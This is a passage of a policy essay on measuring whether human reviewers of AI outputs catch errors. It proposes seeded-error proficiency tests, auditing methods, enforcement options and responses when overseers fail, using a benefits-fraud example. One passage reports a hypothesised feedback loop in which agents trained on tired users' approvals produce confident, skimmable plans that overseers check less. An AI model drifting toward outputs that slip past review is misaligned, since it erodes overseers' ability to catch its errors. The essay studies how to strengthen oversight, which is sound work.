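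The scoring rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology; gynecologic examinations*. At least three pathologists must agree on the right answer for every slide, and a biopsy must confirm any cancer or precancerous change. On the ten-slide test, the technicians who screen slides first earn 10 points for a correct answer and 5 for calling a normal slide abnormal, and they lose 5 for calling a severe lesion normal. Either one missed severe lesion or three false alarms would reduce an otherwise perfect score to 85, which fails the technician.

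The test is strict but provides weak evidence. A set has to include only one slide with a severe lesion, so a technician who misses a quarter of such lesions has a 75 per cent chance of getting that slide right. In 2009 CMS proposed using more slides and testing less often, but the rules still require ten slides a year.

### Which errors count, and how many to catch

An example with invented figures illustrates the choices. A benefits agency uses software to flag claims as probable fraud, and an official reviews each flag. The agency stops the payment only if the official accepts the flag. Its 20 reviewers handle 20,000 flags a year, of which 15 per cent are wrong.

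The drafter could define a wrong flag as one that the evidence in the file disproves, for instance because the software counted the same wages twice. The test should exclude flags that depend on a disputed judgement, because they have no settled answer.

Fraud that the software never flagged needs a different check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, points out that an output doesn't reveal what it omits, so a reviewer would have to redo the work to find out. The benefits officials never see the unflagged claims, so the law should not count their review as a safeguard against missed fraud. The agency should instead check a random sample of unflagged claims.

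Some wrong flags may also never reach the officials. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If the agency acts automatically on high-scoring flags, an excellent detection rate for the rest is misleading. The tester can avoid this by planting wrong flags before the sorting step and counting any that never reach a person as missed.

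Suppose the drafter requires a detection rate of at least 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of at most 10 per cent. An office that just met both requirements would miss 600 of the 3,000 wrong flags and reject 1,700 of the 17,000 correct ones. That makes 2,300 mistakes, compared with 3,000 if nobody reviewed the flags. Without the limit on false alarms, officials could pass the test by rejecting most flags.

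The limits would need revising as the software improved. If only 5 per cent of flags were wrong, an office that just met the limits would save 800 honest people from losing their payments but let through 1,900 fraudulent claims. Legislators, not testers, should decide whether that trade-off is acceptable. They could put the method for setting the limits in the statute and let the regulator update the figures.

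A minimum of 80 per cent is also ambitious. In most recent experiments, people caught fewer than 60 per cent of AI errors, so many agencies would probably fail their first test.

### Whom to test, and under what conditions

The agency should test everyone who can accept a flag, including temporary staff and managers who help when the queue is long. The test should match each person's role. Under the Pap smear rules, a pathologist who sees slides only after a technician has screened them may take the test on screened slides. If the benefits agency has a second official confirm each decision to stop a payment, the tester should send the test case through both officials and record each one's decision.

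Whether a test reflects realistic working conditions can become a legal dispute. US rules let a technician examine up to 100 slides in no less than eight hours, or 12.5 an hour, but the test for technicians who read Pap smears allowed two hours for ten slides, or five an hour. Two consumer groups sued in 1993, arguing that the slower pace did not reflect normal working conditions. A federal court ruled in 1995 that the rules did not strictly conform to the statute, and the government proposed a 45-minute test.

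Nearly all of the roughly 760 comments on that proposal opposed the faster pace. According to CMS, commenters objected that the test contains more abnormal slides than ordinary work and is more stressful, and that 12.5 slides an hour is a maximum, not a target. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1996 and let the government either justify the original pace or change it. The government withdrew its proposal in 2000, and the test still allows two hours.

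Seeding errors in ordinary work avoids most of this argument, because officials work at their usual pace without knowing which files are tests. The drafter would still need to stop the agency from reducing everyone's caseload during the test.

### How many test cases, and how often

If the tester seeds 200 wrong flags over the year, officials may miss at most 30 for the result to support an 80 per cent detection rate with 95 per cent confidence. If she also seeds 400 correct flags, they may reject at most 29 for the result to support a rejection rate within the 10 per cent limit. An office that really catches 90 per cent of wrong flags and rejects 5 per cent of correct ones would pass both parts of the test about 97 per cent of the time. The 600 test files would add 3 per cent to the year's work.

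An office could pass this test and still miss every error of one kind. Suppose the software sometimes merges the records of two people with the same name, so that someone with no other income loses her benefit because of a stranger's fraud. If 29 of the 200 seeded errors were merged records, officials could miss all of them and stay within the limit of 30. Rare, severe errors therefore need their own test and pass mark.

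Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open whether organisations should repeat tests after each software update or change of staff. Because retesting after every small update would be impractical, the agency could keep a fixed set of old claims, run each new version of the software on them, and retest its officials if more than 5 per cent of the flags change. It could also retest when a quarter of the reviewers are new. Both thresholds are arbitrary, but fixed thresholds are easier to enforce than a duty to retest after "significant" changes.

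The agency should publish both rates, the number of test cases and who chose them, so that claimants and journalists can compare offices. It should keep the cases secret so that it can reuse them, and withhold the scores of individual officials.

**Model clause (an illustration only, not taken from any law or proposal)**

> The agency may rely on human review of fraud flags only if a test in the past 12 months shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that its reviewers reject at least 80 per cent of wrong flags and at most 10 per cent of correct flags. A tester independent of the agency and its supplier chooses the test cases, places them in ordinary work and scores the responses. The agency must not change caseloads, staffing or software for the test. The tester reports separately on each type of error that the regulator lists as severe, and reviewers must also meet the regulator's minimum detection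 rate for each type. The agency must arrange a new test within 60 days if an update changes more than 5 per cent of flags on a fixed set of claims, or if a quarter of its reviewers have joined since the last test. It must publish both rejection rates, the number of test cases and the method of choosing them, and must send the regulator the full results. It must not discipline a reviewer solely because of her test results.

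### What an auditor would check

Financial auditors have long dealt with safeguards that exist on paper but may not work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, distinguishes the design of a control from its operating effectiveness in its standard *AS 2201*. Suppose a company requires a manager to compare every large invoice with the original order before she approves payment. The design is effective if this comparison would prevent or detect serious errors when done by a competent person with the necessary authority. The control operates effectively if the manager actually makes the comparison and has that competence and authority. If she signs the invoices without reading them, the control isn't operating effectively, even though its design is sound.

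Most checks that an inspector can make under Article 14 concern design, not whether the reviewers in a particular office notice mistakes.

*AS 2201* ranks four ways of testing a control, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

- asking staff about it;
- watching them do it;
- inspecting the records;
- re-performing it, which means that the auditor does the task again.

An auditor cannot conclude that a control is effective just by asking staff. An approval record may also not show what information the reviewer had or whether she made an independent evaluation, according to a legal commentary published by Mondaq. At the benefits agency, the auditor would re-perform the review by judging a random sample of flags without seeing the officials' decisions. This could also uncover errors that nobody had thought to seed.

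Other parts of the standard would suit human oversight. Auditors seek more evidence where the risk is greater, and consider whether key staff have changed and whether a control depends on a person. They vary their tests each year so that companies can't predict them. They judge how serious a weakness is by what could reasonably go wrong, even if no error has yet occurred. A regulator that followed this rule could act on a poor detection rate before any claimant came forward.

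The comparison with financial auditing has a limit. A benefits official may read every page, follow the procedure exactly and still miss the double-counted wages. An auditor who checked only whether she followed the procedure would call the review effective, so the audit also has to measure how often officials catch errors.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), already has an audit toolkit that covers some of this. In *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to log overrides with reasons, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and write a test plan with a sample size, target accuracy and tolerances. But the targets apply to errors in the system's output, not to the share of those errors that reviewers catch. The ICO lists "mystery shopping", in which testers feed in deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful,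 only as an option to consider.

### Who could test independently

Everyone who knows enough to test the benefits agency's officials either has some reason to be lenient or lacks the staff to test them often. The software supplier knows how its product fails but wants to keep its customers. The agency's internal auditors have access to the files but report to the same leadership as the officials. A private auditor depends on the agency's fee. The regulator is independent but may have few people who can design such tests. Evidence for these concerns comes from US airports, where screeners did better in covert tests run by local officials than when a contractor repeated the tests.

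For Pap smears, laboratories enrol their staff in outside testing programmes that the government approves. An AI regulator could approve organisations to write test cases, place them in an agency's queue and score the results. The regulator would then need to recheck only a sample of their work. Suitable organisations may take time to emerge. No Pap smear testing programme had met the requirements for approval by January 1994, the original deadline for laboratories to enrol.

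Even without outside testers, an agency can separate some of the roles. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action, but accepts that one public body may both justify and scrutinise an assessment. The record would at least show when the same agency had done both.

### Four ways to enforce the duty

A regulator can refuse approval before anyone has been harmed, as vehicle authorities can, but only if someone outside the company has to approve the product. Under the AI Act, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own systems. Early approval would also rest on laboratory results or tests at another organisation, because the buyer's staff would not yet have used the system at work.

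Regulators can use **suspension** to respond to evidence from real use. The Pap smear rules apply it in stages, first to the reader and then to the laboratory. An order that a benefits agency stop using fraud flags is credible only if the agency can manage without them. The ICO's toolkit suggests having a fallback, such as switching to partly or fully manual work, in case reviewers find a serious problem. A regulator that doesn't require such a plan in advance may be unable to suspend a system on which thousands of payments depend.

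Fines suit companies better than public agencies, which pay them with public money. The AI Act provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of most duties on high-risk systems, but leaves each member state to decide how far to fine public bodies. Heavy fines for low detection rates would give organisations a reason to choose easy test cases. It would be better to fine them for failing to test, or for concealing or falsifying results. A regulator can also prove these breaches more easily.

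The fourth option is to take away the legal benefit of human review. In the UK, a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the rules on solely automated decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that without such involvement, the organisation must apply the safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR, which include the right to contest the decision and to obtain human intervention. A stricter law could presume that involvement is not meaningful unless the organisation has a recent test showing that its reviewers catch errors.

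Such a presumption would put the burden of proof on the organisation, as Green wants. A claimant could also use it by asking the agency for its latest result. It would also help with organisations that don't realise they have lost the benefit. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

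The strength of this sanction depends on how much the operator loses. A British employer under the sanction can often keep using its system if it applies the safeguards. The EU's Article 22 is stricter, allowing solely automated decisions with serious effects only in limited circumstances. The benefits agency might accept having to offer appeals and keep stopping payments, so the regulator would still need the power to suspend the system.

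### Three lessons from driving

An organisation can meet an indirect measure of attention even when its reviewers are not attentive. In crashes into emergency vehicles, Teslas recorded hands on the wheel, but the drivers failed to react. Officials could similarly meet a minimum review time or number of overrides without checking anything. Records of review times and overrides can help an auditor decide where to look, but they should not count in law as proof that reviewers catch errors.

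Regulators must also check that a remedy works. Tesla installed its recall update on almost 99 per cent of the affected cars, but there is still no good public evidence on whether drivers became more attentive. Similarly, if the benefits agency reported that 99 per cent of officials had completed a course on automation bias, that would not show whether they caught more errors. After any remedy, the tester should repeat the test with new cases and ideally compare officials who have had the training with those still waiting for it.

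Organisations must send the data to the regulator without being asked, and must include the errors that overseers caught. UN Regulation 171 requires carmakers to report serious collisions and distances driven, but not how often drivers corrected the car in time. The benefits agency should report the number of flags, acceptances and rejections, the results on seeded cases and any successful appeals, separately for each version of the software. The regulator could then check after each update whether officials had become less reliable.

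### Objections

**Burden on small firms.** Langer, Lazar and Baum worry that small businesses without a compliance department may hold back from using AI if they can't tell what the law requires. A published pass mark would reduce that uncertainty, but the test could still be too large for a small firm to run. A recruitment firm with one reviewer and 300 AI recommendations a year can't handle 600 test cases. Its supplier could instead spread 200 seeded errors across 20 small customers, ten at each. The result would be an average, which could hide a firm whose reviewer caught very few errors, so each firm would also need an occasional recheck of its own decisions.

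Financial auditing already allows such flexibility under *AS 2201*, which lets auditors accept less formal documents and alternative controls at smaller companies, provided the evidence still shows that the controls work. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. Under this approach, a small firm could assume that its reviewer catches no errors and use the system only where the system's error rate without review would be acceptable.

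An organisation might game the test by giving test cases to its best reviewers or letting staff consult each other about anything that looks like a test. Laboratories face the same temptation with the samples used to check their accuracy, so CMS's *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements* forbids them to send these samples to another laboratory and requires them to test each one in the same way, and the same number of times, as a patient's sample. A rule for the benefits agency could also ban special handling, and the tester could compare the time officials spend on test files and ordinary files. Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that an organisation can justify almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible one. The regulator should therefore fix the pass mark and scoring method before the test begins.

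Results from tests of human oversight transfer poorly between settings. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticise much of the research on human oversight for relying on artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. Testing the benefits agency's own staff with its own software and caseload avoids most of this problem, but the result applies only to that combination. The law should not let a result from the agency's head office cover a regional office with twice the workload.

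Gaube and colleagues, like the EDPS, warn that overseers may become scapegoats. A testing duty could increase that risk by giving every reviewer a score. In the benefits agency, each of the 20 officials would see only ten seeded wrong flags a year. An official who catches 90 per cent of errors in the long run would still miss two or more in about 26 per cent of years. If all 20 were that good, a manager who disciplined everyone with two or more misses would punish about five of them for bad luck.

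The duty should therefore fall on the agency, which controls the caseload, the software and the consequences of an override. The agency should still respond when an official repeatedly misses obvious errors. Under the Pap smear rules, readers who fail once get another test before they face any restriction, and the laboratory must train them after a second failure. The benefits agency could likewise give more test cases to an official who does poorly and have a colleague recheck her decisions in the meantime. If several officials miss the same kind of error, the agency should first look for the cause in the software or the file.

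## What to do when overseers fail the test

Extra test cases and a colleague's checks can deal with one official who does poorly. When a whole office fails, the organisation has to change the oversight arrangement, and it has four options.

| Option | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the oversight and retest | The organisation can change whatever caused the misses, such as heavy caseloads, and can limit the harm in the meantime | Repairs drag on while errors continue |
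| Withdraw the system and let people decide | The system is unacceptable without effective review, and people do better without it | The old process may make more mistakes, and staff may have lost the skill to run it |
| Let the system act alone under other safeguards | Independent tests show that the system meets the required standard by itself, and the decision needs little discretion | Nobody notices when the system gets worse |
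| Keep the human for another purpose | The person explains decisions or hears objections, and some other safeguard deals with errors | The organisation still presents the person as a check on errors |

Reviewers who miss the pass mark can still be useful. Suppose the officials in the benefits example, who must reject 80 per cent of wrong fraud flags, reject only 60 per cent. They still protect 1,800 of the 3,000 people the software wrongly flags each year, and those 1,800 would lose their payments if the agency dropped the review and acted on every flag. The agency should keep the review while it decides what to do, but it can no longer tell claimants or judges that the review is a reliable safeguard.

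### Repairing the oversight

Repairing the oversight process makes sense when the organisation can find out why overseers missed errors and can fix the cause. To find the cause, it could give the same overseers a second set of files with no time limit and with errors as rare as in the first. If they now catch most of the errors, their caseload is the likely cause of the failure. If they don't, the organisation should examine what the screen shows them or consider whether anyone could do the task.

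Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue for repairing oversight when the system is an AI agent. They want developers to give overseers' needs the same priority as the agent's capability, because now "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has a task to finish and must also approve the agent's steps, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests, people approve without looking closely. Over a longer period they also lose skill, as Bainbridge warned industrial operators would.

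Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If a tired user approves a fluent plan without checking it, the approval counts as a success. The next version may then produce plans that sound more confident and are easier to skim, and users may check those even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and don't measure it in a real product. If it happens, an update could lower the detection rate without the agent making more errors, which is a reason to retest overseers when the style of the output changes.

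Some proposals divide the fixes between developers and the organisations that use agents. A developer could make the agent stop before a consequential action and require the user to verify it explicitly, or group related actions so that the user can judge them together. An employer could enforce breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the task without AI, and keep the overseer's job separate from anyone who gains when the output is approved. If someone misses an error planted as a test, the employer could respond with a break, a change of task or retraining.

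One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because reading an explanation takes attention, which declines with long use.

The evidence for the problem is stronger than the evidence for the remedies. The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues assembles remedies from earlier research and adds a few new ones, but doesn't test them as a package. One of them, asking people to record their own view before they see the AI's, failed to protect doctors in the heart-sound experiment. Breaks and rotation look more promising because they don't rely on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues also admit that monitoring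 reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. They cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. A supplier that made its agent safer to oversee might therefore lose customers to a competitor that didn't, unless the law required both to do so.

Planning the task with the agent, as the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did, should reduce the number of errors. But it won't make anyone better at catching the ones that remain, so the organisation still has to repeat the test.

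Repair also needs a deadline. Without one, an agency could announce a new training course after every failure and keep using the system indefinitely.

### Withdrawing the system

If an algorithm needs so many overrides that policymakers don't trust it without them, Green would have the agency improve it or, if it can't, stop using it. Withdrawal is the right choice when the system makes too many mistakes by itself, reviewers can't correct them, and people make fewer mistakes without it.

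Agencies often don't know how well people perform without the system, and withdrawing it without that information can be a mistake. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) recounts how the city of Flint, Michigan, used a machine-learning tool to identify defective water pipes. The tool was highly effective, but in 2018 the city abandoned it under pressure from residents and returned to human decisions, after which it found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The case shows that residents can be worse off with human decisions, even when they asked for them. It is not evidence against withdrawing a bad system, because nobody had shown that Flint's tool failed a test.

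Withdrawing the software also becomes harder the longer an agency waits. Mitchell and colleagues warn of organisations in which nobody left understands the work well enough to oversee it. Such an organisation could not resume doing the work itself either. Regular practice without the software would keep withdrawal possible, even in offices whose overseers currently pass the test.

### The case for letting the system act alone

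People can make a good system worse. Participants in the lie-detection experiment did so by overriding accurate advice too often. Where reviewers do the same, removing them would prevent mistakes and save the money spent on their wages.

This argument has had supporters in medicine for some time. Nicholson Price, one of the three law professors behind the list of human roles, argued in 2019 that medical AI would do great good and that doctors, who make many mistakes, often wouldn't improve it. In a footnote to the three professors' joint article, Crootof calls his view "techno-utopian" and he calls hers "progress-hating". The article takes no position on which decisions to hand to machines.

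The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the Food and Drug Administration has authorised it and the state allows it. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The American Medical Association warned that leaving doctors out would put patients at risk.

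Renewals are a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug. But 250 cases are too few to rule out rare dangers. If the doctors found no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A dangerous mistake that occurred once in 500 renewals would have about a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 250. The trial also relies at first on doctors noticing the software's errors, an ability that advocates of autonomous AI doubt. The state could test that ability by including some deliberately wrong renewals among the 250.

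The heart-sound experiment is a reason to be cautious about removing doctors altogether. In the last block, when the AI had failed completely, participants still rejected 58 per cent of its wrong recommendations. Without them, every patient would have received the wrong result. An autonomous system therefore needs another way of detecting when its accuracy falls, such as a daily set of cases with known answers and a rule that stops the system when it gets too many wrong.

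Even if reviewers didn't make decisions less accurate, their presence could still mislead the public. Green gives the example of Austria's employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but, when people raised concerns, called it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review. In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) doubts that such review can be thorough, because a company with enough staff to review every decision as though it were their own could have had them make the decisions in the first place.

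### The reviewer as a moral crumple zone

Review can also move blame onto the reviewer. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a "moral crumple zone" as a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

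At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline, although the information in the control room was misleading and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

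Elish finds a more formal version of the problem in aviation. In 2009 the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of the plane, killing all 228 people on board. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The rules don't test whether pilots can manage the handover. If a pilot can't, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot counts as having failed.

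Before the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, sailors misunderstood which station was steering the ship. A notice on the touchscreen identified the station in very small type. Crootof and colleagues report that after the collision, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

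Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators take undeserved blame. She writes about public perceptions, not legal liability. She also includes a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer rather than the operators, partly because the operators had no way of knowing about the overdoses, and partly because the publicity followed months of investigation.

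The Therac-25 case suggests how a failed oversight test could protect reviewers from blame. If an agency has a report on file showing that its officials miss 40 per cent of wrong flags, it can't easily blame a scandal on one careless official, because it knew the safeguard was weak and kept using it.

Removing the overseer would not end misplaced blame. Google's self-driving car programme concluded that it could not reasonably solve the problem of returning control to a driver in difficult situations, and it abandoned that approach. When its cars crashed during tests between 2015 and 2017, the company blamed other drivers for nearly all the crashes. Elish noticed that many were rear-end collisions and wondered whether Google's cars had done things the drivers behind them did not expect. If so, the blame had moved to people outside the car.

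### Why a useless reviewer does not justify full automation

If human reviewers add no accuracy, removing them may not be the right response, because the software may be unacceptable with or without them. Suppose the law allows wrong decisions in at most 5 per cent of cases. The software gets 12 per cent wrong, with or without reviewers, and officials working without the software get 9 per cent wrong. Removing the reviewers would leave the error rate at 12 per cent. The agency should withdraw the software, and then work on reducing the officials' 9 per cent error rate.

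Michigan's unemployment agency had two bad options for identifying fraud, software alone or software with human review. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud. This was probably better than the software alone, but 44 per cent of the findings that a person had reviewed were wrong. The settlement would have protected claimants better if it had also set a limit on wrong findings.

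An unchanged error rate can also hide a real benefit, if reviewers prevent grave errors and introduce only trivial ones.

Only evidence about the system itself can justify full automation. An independent tester should find that the system meets the required standard without human help, including on rare and severe errors and for different groups of people. To replace the reviewer, the organisation also needs to recheck a random sample of decisions and be able to stop the system quickly and undo its decisions. Reversing a decision easily corrects a wrongly refused bus pass, but it cannot undo the harm to a child taken from home because of a wrong prediction.

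### Reasons to keep a person who catches few errors

Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Perhaps the most demanding of the others is individual justice, which *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) defines as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can provide this. An algorithm trained on past cases works by generalising, so a more accurate one still would not provide it.

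Crootof and colleagues give a medical example of what a generalisation can leave out. Software might rate an operation as low-risk on the assumption that surgeons can give a blood transfusion if needed. The assumption is reasonable for most patients, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows the patient can see that the estimate doesn't apply to her. Programmers could in principle add a question about transfusions, but they could not foresee every fact that might matter.

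The objection is stronger still in criminal courts. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that predictive algorithms in judicial decisions are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice, because their authority comes from patterns in a population rather than a careful evaluation of the person. Solove and Matsumi (2024) think algorithms may never be able to handle the moral and emotional side of decisions about people. They add that people are often bad at reviewing an algorithm's output, which is a reason to let people make such decisions themselves rather than check a machine's.

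A person may also want someone to argue with. Clyde argues that people want humans involved because they want decisions that someone can justify to them. He would keep automated decisions out of high-risk settings until machines can deliberate with people on human terms. Crootof and colleagues similarly connect a legal system's legitimacy to people's chance to tell their own story, which requires knowing what the other side has said.

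Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the demand that the state reason about individuals, and wider effects on society. He concludes that none of them justifies such a right. On wider effects, for example, he accepts that machines may increase the power of governments and large companies, but sees little reason to think that scattered individuals could use the right to reduce it. He would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning at least that the tool doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. He leaves open what more it would need to satisfy due process, privacy and equality.

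He also suggests that dealing with a machine can sometimes be more dignified than dealing with an official. People who claim welfare often feel stigmatised, and some might find it easier to deal with software, which doesn't judge them. He gives no evidence from claimants.

Huq and Binns disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Huq thinks machines suit high-volume decisions with plenty of historical data but are not appropriate for decisions with an ethical element. Both would therefore keep a person in charge of deciding whether to take a child into care. They are more likely to disagree about a routine benefit claim. Huq would accept a good machine there, while Binns's argument implies that something is lost if nobody considers the claimant's own circumstances.

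In 2020, Huq found no strong evidence of automation bias in the use of machine learning, but later experiments, such as the mammogram study, provide some. His preferred remedy for over-reliance, frequent auditing, is still reasonable.

Reviewers kept for the sake of dignity and individual justice still have to engage with each case. A doctor at Cigna who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not have considered the patient's circumstances or given her reasons. An organisation that keeps reviewers for these purposes should have to show that they have read the file, heard the affected person's side and been free to change the outcome. A reviewer could do all this well and still miss an arithmetic error that software could catch. But if the missed errors were plain to anyone who read the file, a low detection rate is a warning that reviewers may not be reading it.

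Binns also warns that people may receive human judgment unevenly. If only those who complain get a hearing, confident and well-advised people will benefit most. Huq recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. With a less conscientious official, another applicant in her position might never have learned why she was refused. An agency that lets software decide and has people handle appeals should therefore tell everyone how to reach a person, and also recheck some decisions that nobody has challenged.

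### Whether the rule would reward failure

An organisation that pays for human review may have a financial motive to let it fail. Suppose the benefits agency's 20 reviewers cost £600,000 a year. Under a rule like Walter's, which limits or prohibits oversight that doesn't work, a failed test could save the agency that money. Managers could make reviewers fail without falsifying anything, by raising caseloads or removing useful information from the screen. Clyde predicts, based on his judgment of the industry's record, that technology companies will reduce reviewers' power to a minimum whenever they can.

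Green's scheme creates the opposite incentive, because an agency that can't show effective oversight isn't allowed to use the algorithm in its decisions. Managers who want the algorithm have a reason to help reviewers do well, or to make the test easy. Reviewers who dislike it could get rid of it by failing on purpose, though a tester might notice if they did much better on similar files without it.

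The most important protection is that a failed test should never give permission to automate. The organisation should have to apply for that separately, with evidence that the system meets the standard alone. In the benefits example, an office that barely passed the test would let through 600 wrong flags out of 20,000, or 3 per cent. To match that, the software alone would have to cut its share of wrong flags from 15 per cent to 3 or less. Overloading the reviewers would not help the agency reach that figure, because their performance doesn't affect the software's own error rate.

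When overseers fail the test, the agency should also face a penalty until it fixes the problem, without passing it on to claimants or individual reviewers.

**Model clause (an illustration only, not taken from any law or proposal)**

After its reviewers fail a test, and until they pass a new one, the agency must continue to have people review every fraud flag and must not stop a payment before the claimant has had a hearing. If the reviewers have not passed within six months, the agency must stop using the flags. The agency may use the software without review only if the regulator approves, based on an independent test showing with 95 per cent confidence that at most 3 per cent of flags are wrong. The regulator must refuse approval if, in the previous 12 months, the agency has reduced its reviewers' time, information or authority without good reason. The agency is liable for every payment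 it wrongly stops, whether or not a reviewer accepted the flag.

The hearing protects claimants during the six months. It also ensures that an agency saves nothing by failing the test, since hearings take more staff time than reviews. The deadline keeps repairs from going on indefinitely. The rule on reviewers' time, information and authority is partly a backstop, but it also protects claimants from an agency that weakens its review while it waits for approval.

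A sample of 99 flags with no errors would be enough to meet the 3 per cent limit. But software whose flags were wrong 1 per cent of the time would produce such a sample only about 37 per cent of the time, so a sensible agency would ask for a longer test. The agency could also meet the limit by having the software flag only the most obvious fraud. Fewer honest people would then lose their payments, but more fraud would go undetected, and legislators would have to decide whether to accept that.
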